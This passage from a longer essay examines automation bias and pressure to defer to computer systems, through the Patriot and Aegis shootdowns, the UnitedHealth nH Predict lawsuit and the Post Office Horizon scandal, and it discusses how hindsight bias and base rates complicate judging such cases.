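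Lützhöft and Dekker's argument is convincing about the small letters and the radar, but less so about the missing buoy. They suggest that the second officer may have reported passing the buoy because, to him, it meant a position the ship had reached. But a sighting would have confirmed the ship's position without relying on the GPS, and the captain's standing orders required officers to report a buoy they had failed to see. By giving a false answer, the second officer deprived the captain of that check.

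### Two air defence systems

The officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have drifted into trusting their equipment, but an organization can also teach its staff to trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both can fire automatically unless a person stops them, or leave the decision to a person. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army encouraged its crews to defer to the machine, while the Navy encouraged its crews to rely on their own judgment.

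During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

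With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of false alarms was dangerous. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The system and its crews made a fatal mistake on only about one sortie in 20,000, but 18% of the engagements were mistakes. An operator who knew only how rarely Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile would have been far too confident when it reported a missile.

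Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this trust developed. Early studies, some of them his own, suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step. The Army was very pleased with the results. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic mode was the default in Army guidance.

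The Army therefore gave opposite instructions about similar equipment at different times. Comparing the two periods is in some ways a better test of doctrine than comparing the Army with the Navy, but it does not isolate the effect of doctrine, because the Army had upgraded Patriot in the meantime and was using it against a different threat.

The two shootdowns also seem to have involved different mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified target, which is a commission error. Hawley's account of the loss of the F-18 does not fit that description. After the Tornado incident, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. When interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the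 launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the units below him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

That officer had not accepted a recommendation to fire. He either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot what that mode would do. Teaching officers to doubt Patriot's output might not have prevented this, but a clear display of the mode might have.

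Trust in automation was only one of several causes. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that Patriot units often had little information from other air defence systems. It added that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

The Navy's best-known disaster with Aegis came in July 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly indicated a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. They might not have fired if they had relied more on the system. This is under-reliance, although the crew may have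 misread the display rather than knowingly rejected it.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that training people to be sceptical of a machine does not remove the danger. But the training manual they quote as evidence of the Navy's scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The Navy may already have been sceptical in 1988, or the shootdown may have made it more cautious. The manual also told crews that if time was short and an aircraft did not send the correct identification signal, they must assume it was an enemy, so distrust of equipment can still lead a crew to fire.

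Official findings may reveal little about the role of automation, as in a more recent case. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the 152-page investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary does not mention automation. Crew members who keep quiet when a superior is wrong are deferring to a person, so retraining them to question the computer would not help much.

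### An insurer's alleged 1% target

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns pressure on staff to agree with an algorithm. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million patients in a database. UnitedHealth has owned naviHealth, the company behind the algorithm, since 2020. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to the government's health insurance for older people.

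In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care. They also allege that employees had a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, and that those who departed from its predictions were disciplined and dismissed, even when a patient needed more care.

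UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs first sued in November 2023, the company said that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

If the allegation is true, this is an almost pure case of pressure to comply. An employee who thought a patient needed another week of care would have had the same reason to keep quiet as the council clerk whose manager counts overrides. But the plaintiffs were patients, not employees, and their complaint takes the target and the punishments from a November 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, which relied on accounts from staff. The complaint later repeats the claim about punishments "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but does not know first-hand.

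The complaint does not make clear whether the 1% target applied to each patient's stay or to the total for a group of patients. If it applied to each stay, an employee would have almost no room for judgment, because 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the total for 50 such patients, she would have ten days to spare. She could give one patient an extra week, but she would soon have to refuse extra days to others or send someone home early to make up for it.

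The plaintiffs' best-known claim, that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, is much weaker than it sounds. It rests on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal, but the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, which doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though some of them may be too ill to do so. The 0.2% figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

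In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not confirm that the 1% target existed.

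When the plaintiffs filed their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) on 17 August, the two sides were still arguing about which documents UnitedHealth had to produce. UnitedHealth also wanted to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. Expert reports were due within weeks, and the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected policyholders. The allegations about staff had not been tested at trial.

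A trial might not settle them either. The remaining legal claims concern what UnitedHealth promised its customers, and one of the plaintiffs' main arguments is that customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review of their claims. A court could decide that without ruling on whether employees were afraid to disagree with the algorithm. The case could also end in a settlement. Even so, internal documents could show whether the target existed and what happened to people who missed it. A survey of managers could not establish this for any particular firm.

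### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain's Post Office scandal, people came under pressure because a computer system's records appeared to incriminate them. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, into its branches. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, ran many of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to cover it. It ended the contracts of some who could not pay or explain the shortfall, and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting.

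In *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by about 550 claimants, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736. Later counts of convictions, which include cases brought by other authorities, exceed 900.

An earlier judgment in the same case, from March 2019, describes how the pressure worked. The standard contract for many subpostmasters made them liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated them as liable for shortfalls they could not explain. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster had to declare the branch's accounts before she could continue trading. Horizon let her pay the shortfall or, if it was large enough, accept it as a debt to settle later, but it had no option to dispute the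 figure. She could ring a helpline, but many subpostmasters said it had told them nobody else was having such problems.

Suppose Horizon shows a £2,000 shortfall in a branch where the subpostmaster has counted the cash three times. She can pay £2,000 that she does not owe, or declare that the cash is there and risk prosecution for false accounting. If she does neither, she may lose the branch, and perhaps the home above it. She could therefore decide to pay even if she doesn't trust Horizon.

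Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with the Horizon accounting system and had, in effect, required defendants to prove that the system was wrong. The court upheld three other convictions because those cases did not depend on Horizon's figures.

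The subpostmasters' case fits Nozick's account of coercion better than the clerk's annual review does, because many subpostmasters paid at least partly to avoid consequences the Post Office had threatened. The threats were also illegitimate, as moralised views of coercion require, since the Post Office was demanding money it had no right to.

Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a notable case of automation bias, in which users willingly accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them. That may describe some of the investigators and managers who believed Horizon's figures over the protests of hundreds of people with clean records. English law encouraged the same attitude, because courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. But automation bias is a poor description of subpostmasters who disputed the figures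 and paid anyway. Others paid because they believed Horizon and assumed that they or their staff had made a mistake.

In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of the Post Office's Horizon software could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. An employee who should have known may have trusted Horizon too much, while one who knew and said nothing was protecting the Post Office, their own job or both.

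Williams also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes it hard to judge fairly what people should have noticed beforehand. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Red lights to port are an obvious warning to someone who knows that the Royal Majesty hit a shoal near Nantucket, but they were a minor oddity to an officer who thought he was far out at sea.

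Hawley makes the same criticism of an Army board that investigated the loss of the F-18. The board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he had enough evidence to stop the attack after the missile was launched. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and says the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, which was to trust Patriot.

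Judging people by rules and warnings that existed before the accident can limit the bias. The second officer on the Royal Majesty broke a standing order when he failed to report the missing buoy, which would have been a breach even if the ship had reached Boston safely. No similar rule required him to set his radar to 12 miles. The autopilot's manual had also warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly, so the risk of complacency was foreseeable.

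Lützhöft and Dekker try to avoid hindsight by assuming that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention. This assumption is useful for finding flaws in equipment, but a sufficiently sympathetic writer can make almost any decision seem reasonable, including telling the captain about a buoy one has not seen. Dekker objects to "complacency" as an explanation because no finding could refute it, and the same objection applies here.

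Witnesses may misremember or have reasons to mislead. The chief officer's account of checking Loran-C does not fit the ship's position. An employee accused of following an algorithm too closely may say she was afraid of her manager, who may say she was free to disagree. Documents written at the time are usually better evidence of motive, which is why the investigator's report in Jo Hamilton's case was so damaging to the Post Office.

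Even a fair account of one accident cannot show how often such accidents happen. Suppose the Royal Majesty's officers had checked the GPS against Loran-C every hour for the three years the ship had been in service. They would have made about 26,000 checks, and if these had prevented the $7 million accident, each would have been worth about $270. But this estimate includes only a ship that is known to have run aground. The autopilot's maker sold 14 of these systems to owners of passenger ships. If the other 13 ships had sailed for just as long without a similar accident, each check would have been worth about $19. A check that takes a minute or two would still be worthwhile, but the estimate based on the Royal Majesty alone would be 14 times too high.

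A case also can't easily show what would have happened without the machine. Ships ran aground long before they had GPS. The NTSB notes that a Norwegian organization that sets standards for ships began working on bridge design in the early 1970s because human error was causing so many groundings and collisions. A Patriot crew that controlled every step by hand might not have shot down the Tornado and the F-18, but it might have let a ballistic missile through. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably succeeded against all nine missiles it engaged.

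Even if documents proved that the 1% target existed in the UnitedHealth case, they would not show why an employee kept a stay close to the algorithm's prediction. She may have feared for her job, or she may have thought the prediction was about right. If UnitedHealth introduced the target on a particular date, its records could show whether employees had departed from the algorithm more often before then, for patients with similar needs. A sudden drop in how often they departed from it would be good evidence that the target changed their decisions, though not that the earlier decisions were better for the patients.
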